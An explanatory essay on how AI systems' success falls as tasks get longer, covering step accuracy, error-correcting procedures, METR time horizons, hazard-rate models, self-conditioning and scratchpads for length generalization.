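# Measuring whether AI systems can build procedures that reach arbitrary reliability

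## What it means for a procedure to reach arbitrary reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what it should. Large language models get most small operations right and a few wrong. People now give them tasks made up of hundreds or thousands of such operations, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. A system can get through a long task by making fewer mistakes, or by following a procedure that catches and repairs them. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that this kind of error correction could in principle make dependable machines out of undependable parts. Testing how often an AI system gets a single operation right may not show whether it can devise such a procedure.

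Suppose a careful person uses long multiplication to multiply two 25-digit numbers on paper, giving a product of about 50 digits. This takes about 1,200 small operations, made up of 625 single-digit multiplications and roughly 600 additions. If the person gets one operation in a hundred wrong, they will make about a dozen mistakes on average, and the chance of making none is around six in a million.

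Yet the same person can get the right product by writing down every intermediate digit, doing each operation a second time without looking at the first result, and redoing any operation where the two results disagree. A mistake then survives only if the person writes the same wrong digit twice. If slips are independent and every wrong digit is equally likely, the chance of a mistake anywhere on the page drops to about 1.4%. Requiring three matching results instead of two lowers it to about 15 in a million. The person is no better at multiplying digits than before, and the more reliable procedure takes more time and paper.

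Assuming that errors are independent makes doing work twice and comparing the results look more reliable than it is. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, traces the practice to the 1940s, when verification machines compared two sets of punched cards. It is convenient because nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. But Nakata also cites research in which 10 to 15% of typing errors got through double entry, and a study of children's arithmetic in which some kinds of mistake recurred 34% of the time. At the typists' rate, one or two of the dozen slips on the page would remain after the comparison. And a person who believes that seven eights are 54 will write 54 however often they repeat the sum, so catching that mistake requires a different sort of check, such as a printed multiplication table.

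### How often people slip

One error in a hundred actions is a realistic rate for a person. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the long-run rate at 1 to 5 errors per 100 actions for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as calculating or writing a line of a program. *Medication Dosage Miscalculations* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2020) cites published error rates of 1 to 3% for arithmetic. People are more accurate at mechanical acts such as typing, for which *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives an accuracy of 99.5 to 99.8%.

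*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) used a survey of engineering undergraduates to set the error rate for a single arithmetic operation. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, collects error data from many fields for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Action | Errors per 100 | Source |
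|---|---|---|
| Routine, well-practised step in a German nuclear plant | about 0.1 | Xing and colleagues |
| Looking up a value in a table | 1.3 | Stewart |
| Calculation with one operation | 1.3 | Stewart |
| Calculation with six operations | 7.7 | Stewart |
| Writing a line of code | 1.9 to 3.7 | Panko |
| Filling a spreadsheet cell, in laboratory studies | 3.9 | Panko |
| Pilot reading back a message with 5 key items | 3.6 | Xing and colleagues |
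| Pilot reading back a message with 15 key items | 23 | Xing and colleagues |

These numbers come from different kinds of study, so small gaps between rows mean little. The six-operation figure is six times the one-operation figure because earlier experiments had found a roughly linear rise. The pilots' errors grow faster than linearly. The pilots had to remember the whole message, which the person multiplying on paper doesn't have to do.

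Practice reduces errors only up to a point. According to Panko, error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months on a task, and experienced workers make perhaps half as many errors as beginners. Inspection also misses many errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. A single inspector reading program code found only 20 to 40%, which is why software firms inspect code in teams.

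How a person responds to a suspicious result matters much more. In Stewart's simulation of engineers designing a concrete beam, the average number of errors per design fell from 0.285 to 0.076 when the engineers rechecked their work whenever a number looked unreasonable. Errors in six-operation calculations fell by more than 90%, but errors in reading values from tables fell by only 30%, presumably because a wrong entry often looks as plausible as the right one. The simulation depends on Stewart's guess at what an engineer would find unreasonable, so the exact size of the gain deserves little weight.

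### Terms

The same vocabulary serves for a person with a pencil and for an AI system.

- A *step* is the smallest unit of work that a given test scores as right or wrong. In the multiplication it is one operation on digits.
- A *chain* is a sequence of n steps in which each depends on the result of the one before.
- *Step accuracy*, written p, is the probability that the system does a step correctly when the input to that step is correct. The step error rate is 1 − p. If p stays constant, mistakes are independent and nothing repairs them, a chain succeeds with probability pⁿ.
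- The *target failure probability*, written δ, is the largest acceptable chance that the whole task comes out wrong.
- A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate result. It may be the same model that produced the result, another model, a suite of software tests, or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line.
- A *harness* is the ordinary software around a model. It manages the model's context (the text the model has in front of it), its memory, tools and checks, and repeated calls to it.

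### The definition

A system has *arbitrary reliability* on a class of tasks if, for every length n and every δ > 0, it can carry out a procedure that fails on a task of length n with probability at most δ. The resources the procedure needs must also grow slowly in n and in 1/δ.

The target error rate can be arbitrarily small but not zero, so the definition does not require perfection. The procedure may change with the target and the task length. For example, a stricter target may require a third copy of each digit. The system carrying out the steps stays the same. The property is specific to a class of tasks, so someone may have it for multiplication but not for translating poetry, where two versions can differ without either being wrong.

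A procedure with decent step accuracy cannot necessarily reach arbitrary reliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition for procedures that decide each step by a vote among repeated attempts. It analyses a simplified case in which the right answer competes with a single wrong one. If the right answer is the more likely of the two, a large enough winning margin in the vote can achieve any error rate above zero. A person who thinks seven eights are 54 does not meet this condition, and more votes would only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

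The definition needs its clause about resource use because without it, procedures that nobody could run would qualify. For example, a system with 99% step accuracy and a perfect checker that examines only the final answer could meet any reliability target by repeating the whole chain until the checker accepts an answer. This takes about 23,000 attempts on average for a chain of 1,000 steps, and more than 500 million for 2,000 steps. Doubling the length squares the number of attempts, so a chain of a million steps would take more attempts than anyone could run.

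"Slowly" can reasonably be read as growth that is roughly linear in the chain's length, n, and logarithmic in 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive growth of about this order in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, for a family of tasks in which a wrong step leaves no trace that could reveal it later. If the harness gets no feedback about correctness and can only sample each step repeatedly before moving on, then at a fixed step accuracy the number of model calls grows in proportion to n·log(n/δ), and no procedure of this type achieves slower growth. For a chain of 1,000 steps, tightening the target from one failure in a hundred to one in a million less than doubles the number of calls.

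The resources a procedure uses also depend on the harness around the model. In the theory of Zhao and colleagues, the harness may copy, store and move intermediate results, but it can produce task content only through a counted call to the model or a tool. Any difference in resource use between two harnesses around the same model must then come from how they organise the work. For example, one harness might show the model only the result that the next step needs, while another shows it the full history at every step. Over n steps, the amount of text the model must read grows in proportion to n in the first design and to n² in the second. With 1,000 steps of equal size, the model reads roughly 500 times as much text in the second design. A claim that a model "can" reach some target is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness and the budget.

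### Three abilities behind one score

A system that completes a long task correctly may have relied on any mix of three abilities. The first is step accuracy. The second is *procedure following*, which means carrying out a reliable procedure that someone else designed, without skipping checks or losing its place. The third is *procedure building*, which means working out, for a new task, what to write down, where mistakes are likely, how to notice them and how to respond.

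Nakata describes a Japanese food factory that illustrates the difference between following a procedure and building one. Workers had to make many checks each day, some every three hours and others on different cycles, and they sometimes forgot. The design was at fault because the end of the previous job triggered each check, so a worker who forgot the job also forgot the check. On outside advice, the factory scheduled the checks to start on the hour. The workers had followed the old procedure as well as they could without noticing its flaw. Nakata argues that a reminder from the clock carries less risk of omission, but gives no before-and-after figures.

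In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). To measure execution alone, they gave language models a small dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told the models which words to look up, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or prior knowledge.

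Building a procedure takes more than planning in this sense. A perfect plan for the 50-digit product lists all 1,200 operations in the right order, but a person who follows it once will almost certainly get the wrong answer, because the plan has no steps for catching and correcting mistakes. The running-total test also prescribes no checks, so it measures how far a model can follow a plan without them. This is easier to set up than a test of how well a model carries out a procedure that includes corrections.

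In the million-step result of Meyerson and colleagues, the models worked inside a procedure that people had designed, with error correction at every step. The researchers assume that the steps are defined in advance, and they leave open how a system might discover good ways to split a task by itself. Their success is strong evidence about what ordinary models can do within a good procedure, but very little evidence about whether those models could have designed one.

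Two systems can be equally accurate on each step but differ greatly in how well they build procedures. Suppose two hypothetical systems, A and B, each have a step accuracy of 99%, and each is given a chain of 1,000 steps and a budget of 5,000 step attempts. A uses its budget to run the whole chain five times. B attempts each step five times and takes the majority answer before moving on. Assume that mistakes are independent, and count a step as failed whenever three or more of B's five attempts are wrong.

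| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 99% | 99% |
| Chain of 1,000 steps, one pass | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Same chain, 5,000 attempts, own procedure | at most 0.02% | 99% |
| Same chain, 5,000 attempts, B's procedure supplied | 99% | 99% |

The 0.02% for A is generous because it counts a success if any of the five runs is right, and A would still have to know which one. The last row assumes that A can follow instructions, so it performs as well as B once a person gives it B's procedure. The two systems would score the same on a benchmark of single steps, or on a benchmark of long chains that allowed only one pass or supplied a well-built harness. They differ only when each has a budget and must decide for itself how to use it.

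Evaluators can't tell from step accuracy alone how long a task an AI system can complete. Step accuracy determines how far a single uncorrected pass is likely to get. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 69 steps fails more often than it succeeds. Meyerson and colleagues point out that people might call a benchmark solved at 99%, but a system with that accuracy on each step would be expected to fail after only 100 steps of a million-step task. The system's ability to build procedures determines what it can achieve when it has time and money but must design the work itself. An evaluator who concluded from 99% step accuracy that 1,000-step tasks were out of reach would be right about a system that makes a single uncorrected pass, but badly wrong about one that can build a procedure to correct its errors.

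## How errors accumulate as tasks get longer

With a constant step accuracy p and no correction of errors, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. To find how long such a chain can get before the success rate drops to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a step accuracy of 99.9%, half of all runs fail by about step 693, compared with step 69 at 99%. At the same step accuracy, a higher success rate requires a much shorter chain of steps.

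| Step accuracy | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. A system whose 50% length doubles every year, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, needs step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Its yearly gain in accuracy shrinks from 21 points to 4.

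The formula pⁿ is accurate only if errors are independent, occur at a constant rate, and are never corrected. Real systems rarely meet these conditions, so long tasks can be harder or easier than pⁿ suggests. For example, a model may become less accurate as its context fills up, or an agent may notice a mistake and undo it.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

The running-total test of Sinha and colleagues nearly meets the formula's conditions, because the model only has to follow the plan it is given. The dictionary held 100 common five-letter words with values between −99 and 99, and the researchers named one word per turn. They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without writing out any working.

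All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%. Larger models went considerably more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, although the task needed no knowledge that a small model might lack.

Models were close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given in the prompt, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. An evaluator who put the accuracy on isolated lookups and additions into the formula would have badly overestimated how long a task these models could complete.

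### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it might have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the record was entirely correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 avoided almost all of this decline. But accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record, and larger models were no less prone to this effect, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suspect that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a string of wrong answers with another.

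"Thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after a record with no errors. Their training may explain this, since it rewards success at the task. The harness also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Deleting older turns reduced it, but that works here only because the next step needs just the latest total.

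If a run counts as failed at its first mistake, self-conditioning cannot cause the failure, because the record contains no mistakes until then. The effect matters after that mistake. If a procedure relies on a model to correct its own mistakes, the model has to do so when its accuracy has already dropped.

Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated how many resembled it. Their estimates were about 20% on GAIA, which sets questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates rest on subjective readings of transcripts, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the start.

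### How many steps a model can do in one go

The same researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model got beyond six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. Thinking models got much further. The last column below gives the step error rate at which the formula would produce each result.

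| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied error rates are rough because the researchers ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times, and a true success rate of 90% instead of 80% would halve the error rate. Thinking models can also correct mistakes in their reasoning before they answer, so these figures reflect both step accuracy and error correction. All four models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

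A neural network could in principle add up a list in parallel rather than step by step, so the researchers repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again made a large difference.

Parallel attempts did not have the same effect. The researchers sampled a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model several times at each turn and took the majority answer, using as much text in total as the model would have written when reasoning. Voting helped only marginally, possibly because repeated samples tended to go wrong in the same places. The model remained less reliable than a larger one that answered once, and fell even further short of its own performance with reasoning.

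### Longer written procedures

Newer models also struggle with long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt gave two starting numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, each using earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. It also fell by about 24 points when steps could use any of the last seven results instead of only the most recent.

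These figures average results from very different models, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion. Two of the smaller ones scored so low at every length that they had little room to fall, while several others, including Kimi K2.5, lost more than 55 points. The figures would contradict the formula if they described a single system, because a success rate of 63% over 5 steps implies a step accuracy of about 91%, and at that rate only about 0.015% of 95-step procedures would succeed.

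Some long procedures are also easier than they look. One set of problems used only multiplication and started from numbers between 0 and 1. After enough steps the product rounds to 0.000, so a model can give the right answer without tracking the intermediate results.

The models seldom replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Panda and colleagues also scored each run as correct if any of its answers was right, rather than only if the first was. This raised accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points.

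Average success rates over different systems generally fall more slowly than pⁿ, because the weak systems fail at shorter lengths and the strong ones account for most of the successes at longer lengths. Averages over different kinds of tasks behave the same way, which makes the best-known measurements of AI on realistic work harder to interpret.

### Time horizons

The steps in realistic work vary in size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task that it completes half the time. The paper found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and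 tool use.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs each model six times on every task in a suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the time humans take to complete each task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses those success rates.

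Horizons have grown from about an hour to about a week in less than two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to test it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

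METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

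These horizons mostly describe work with a clear test of success. The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

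Human time is also an imperfect stand-in for the number of steps. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, video length made little difference to how well models answered questions about a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video.

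Even in METR's software tasks, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If each minute carried the same risk of failure, a system that succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

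### Constant and declining hazard

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied pⁿ to METR's results by treating each minute a task takes a human as a step. The paper uses a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

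On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord found that an exponential curve fit the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter per AI model instead of two. Ord took this to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

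Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It can be written as

success at length t = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk and k sets how the risk changes with length. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the human testers. With k at 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the exponent (λt)ᵏ by about 1.5 instead of 2. Newer models had a lower λ but about the same k.

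The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The table compares three curves that pass through that point.

| Curve | Success on a 160-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 20% | 10 hours | 24 minutes |

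In Hamilton's comparison, the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible curve before looking at the data, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR's data are therefore very weak evidence of how far an agent is from high reliability, even on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

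### Mixed tasks can look like recovery

A declining hazard could mean that agents recover from their errors, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape without any recovery, as Ord warned in the first essay. METR's curves compare different tasks of different lengths and use only the pass or fail result at the end of each run, so they don't show whether agents recovered during a task.

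Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each group.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant-hazard forecast from the 1-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
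| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | under 0.01% | 25% | 1% |

A Weibull curve fitted to these averages has a k of about 0.45. This is lower than Hamilton's typical figure for AI models, even though the imaginary agent never corrects anything.

METR's tasks do look like a mixture of this kind. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

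Nguyen and Fithian build such differences into their statistical model by giving each task its own difficulty and letting repeated runs by the same system on the same task resemble each other. Their model predicted held-out results better overall than a standard logistic fit.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. According to Ord, the testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would give about 6%. This slower decline may mean that the testers corrected their mistakes better than AI agents do, but it could also result from pooling strong and weak testers.

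Agents may still recover from mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to the ability to adapt to them. But the shape of the curve does not measure that ability. To measure it, researchers would have to compare longer and shorter versions of the same task, or check the runs for mistakes that the agent later repaired.

### Length as difficulty

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* also offers an explanation of METR's curve that doesn't involve errors accumulating. Hilton observes that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard subtask, and approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest part.

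In this model, a task draws T random numbers and an AI system draws M numbers from the same distribution. The system succeeds if it has the highest number. Each of the M + T numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is M / (M + T). If T is proportional to human time, this formula is METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1.

Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, and 0.56 for people. Most were a little below 1, as one would expect if human time is a noisy measure of T. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, as the theoretical model implies, but this adds no separate support because METR read both horizons off a logistic curve whose slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.01.

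Ord replied that a more natural model would have the system face every subtask in turn, each with its own chance of success. Ord's constant hazard would then be the special case in which all subtasks are equally hard, and Hilton's model would be close to the case in which one subtask is much harder than the rest. Hilton agrees that an ideal model would combine both effects, but doubts that the data are good enough to fit such a model.

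These explanations call for different remedies. If small slips add up, a procedure that checks and repeats steps can help an agent finish longer tasks. If one subtask is beyond the agent, repeating it will rarely help, and the agent needs a different approach. GPT-5's results near its horizon suggest that both problems occur. Repetition and checking can help most on the tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded.

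### The claim that success falls faster than pⁿ

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Beyond pass@1* that success declines faster as tasks get longer than independent errors would predict. They tested 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer ones.

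To show this, they assume that the tasks lasting 30 minutes to 2 hours take about four times as many steps as the shortest ones, so they raise a model's success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. This predicts a success rate of 33% for Qwen3 30B, which scored only 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63%, against a prediction of about 30%.

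The claim fits the results better for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, where the researchers square the short-task rate to get a prediction. Six of the ten models fell below that prediction, one of them only slightly. On longer tasks, the decline slowed and then stopped, while a faster-than-exponential decline should have grown steeper.

Differences between tasks probably explain much of the levelling off. Some document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only 4 to 8 actions. When scoring gives partial credit, scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest, while scores for programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

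Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to positively correlated errors, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. That tendency is plausible, but at a fixed average error rate it usually makes a flawless run more likely. Consider two steps, each with an error rate of ε. The chance that both go right is

1 − 2ε + P(both go wrong) = (1 − ε)² + C

where C is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when they tend to occur together. At an error rate of 10%, independent errors leave 81% of runs flawless. If the two errors always coincided, 90% of runs would be flawless.

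The paper correctly shows that correlation widens the spread in the number of errors per run. It then derives an upper limit on success that falls as the correlation rises. In the example where errors always coincide, that limit is about 75%, well below the true success rate of 90%.

The gap between the actual success rate and the rate predicted by assuming independent errors grows with task length. Suppose one run in ten has a 10% chance of error at each step and the other nine have none, for an average of 1%. Over 100 steps, 90% of runs are flawless, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. When errors cluster because some runs have higher error rates than others, success is at least as likely as under independence for the same average error rate. With three or more steps, some less common patterns of correlation can make success less likely than under independence.

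As further evidence of correlation, Khanal and colleagues cite runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. This fits Hilton's emphasis on difficulty at least as well, since long tasks may begin with harder subtasks.

Success can fall faster than pⁿ if steps get harder, or the model gets less accurate, while the run is still free of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models were less accurate by turn 100 even when all their previous steps were correct. A harness may be able to limit this loss of accuracy by keeping the context short, provided it preserves everything the next step needs.

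## Written working and procedures that fail on longer inputs

The formula pⁿ assumes that a system carries out the same kind of step however long the task is. This is plausible for a system that has learned a procedure such as long addition, which works for numbers of any length because every column needs the same operation. A system that has only learned patterns in short examples may have no method that works on longer ones. *Length generalization*, performing correctly on inputs longer than those seen in training, therefore helps show whether a model has learned a procedure or a pattern.

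Patterns can supply much of the answer to a short problem. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digits of the factors narrow down the first digit of the product. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that language models picked up both patterns, so they could get parts of an answer right without multiplying.

Random problems can hide a faulty method too. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that random sums rarely contain a long chain of carries like the one in 381 + 619, which carries through every column. A model that looked only three columns back to decide whether to carry would fail on fewer than one in twenty random sums of 50-digit numbers. A good test needs inputs that are longer than the training examples and chosen so that every step affects the answer.

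### A scratchpad for addition

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers and passes its input through them once for each token (a word, part of a word or, here, a digit) that it writes. If it must answer without written working, it has the same number of layers to compute the first digit of a 300-digit sum as of a 3-digit sum, even though the first digit of the longer sum may depend on a carry through all 300 columns.

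*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a *scratchpad* before answering. Its scratchpad for 29 + 57 has four lines, and C stands for the carry.

| Line the model writes | What the model has done |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Copied the problem and set the carry to 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | Added 9 and 7, written 6 and carried 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | Added 2, 5 and the carried 1, written 8 and carried 0 |
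| 0 8 6 | Put the last carry in front |

The model then gives the answer, 86. It needs only the previous line to write each new one, and the arithmetic is no harder in column 50 than in column 2. The carry and the finished digits are in the text, where the model can reread them, so its layers don't have to track every column at once.

Writing also removes small inaccuracies inside the network, because the model has to output a definite digit. None of the inaccuracy reaches the next line if that digit is right, but a wrong digit carries the whole mistake forward. The scratchpad has no line for checking, so it makes each step easier but doesn't correct wrong digits.

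### What a transformer can express, learn and run

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier theoretical results on how much written working adds in principle. Without it, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in the class TC⁰, roughly those that shallow parallel circuits can handle. If the written working can grow polynomially with the length of the input, a transformer with suitable weights can compute any function in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

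Training may not find those weights. Abbe and colleagues gave transformers a list of connections between points and asked whether two points lay on the same loop. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with the size of the loops, and a network with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for loops of seven or more points after 100,000 training iterations. When the training examples included a written trace of the path around the loop, transformers learned the task easily.

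The researchers proved that a network trained from random weights on final answers alone cannot efficiently learn a variant of the loop task, even with a scratchpad. The proof does not apply to pretrained language models, whose training data already includes many written procedures.

A model that has learned the right algorithm can still make errors when executing it. The theoretical constructions produce every token exactly, but a model with a step error rate of 0.1% that writes out a 10,000-step computation finishes without an error about once in 22,000 runs.

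Dziri and colleagues derive a limit for models that occasionally recover. Suppose a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and returns from a wrong value to the right one with probability at most c. As the chain grows, its chance of being right at the end falls to at most

c / (c + ε)

With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. The researchers assume that c is small because a model working from a wrong value could reach the right one only by luck. They suggest that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. But the limit depends on the procedure as well as the model. If a procedure found and fixed half the mistakes at every step, c would be 50% and the limit would rise to 98%.

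### Early experiments, 2021 to 2024

The first studies of scratchpads and longer inputs tested models far weaker than current ones, so their results are out of date. The studies are still useful because the researchers knew which input lengths each model had trained on for the task, which outsiders rarely know about a commercial model.

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) used two tasks in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. One was parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The other was working out the final value of a variable in a short program that sets variables to true or false.

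| Study | Task | Training lengths | Test lengths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Addition with a scratchpad | 1–8 digits | 9–10 digits | Accuracy rose with model size; models without a scratchpad failed completely |
| Anil and colleagues | Parity, no scratchpad | 10–21 bits | 3–40 bits | Near perfect at trained lengths, poor beyond |
| Anil and colleagues | Variable assignment, no scratchpad | 3–8 lines | 3–19 lines | Near perfect at trained lengths, poor beyond |
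| Dziri and colleagues | Multiplication, with and without a scratchpad | Up to 4 digits per number | Larger problems | Near perfect on trained sizes, sharp fall beyond |
| Zhou and colleagues | Counting from one number to another | Up to 60 numbers | Up to 150 numbers | Near perfect |
| Zhou and colleagues | Addition in ordinary format | Various | 5 or more tokens longer | No better than chance |
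| Abbe and colleagues | Addition with an inductive scratchpad | Up to 10 or 4 digits | 18 or 26 digits | Succeeded, depending on the format |
| Abbe and colleagues | Parity with an inductive scratchpad | Up to 30 bits | 50–55 bits | Succeeded |

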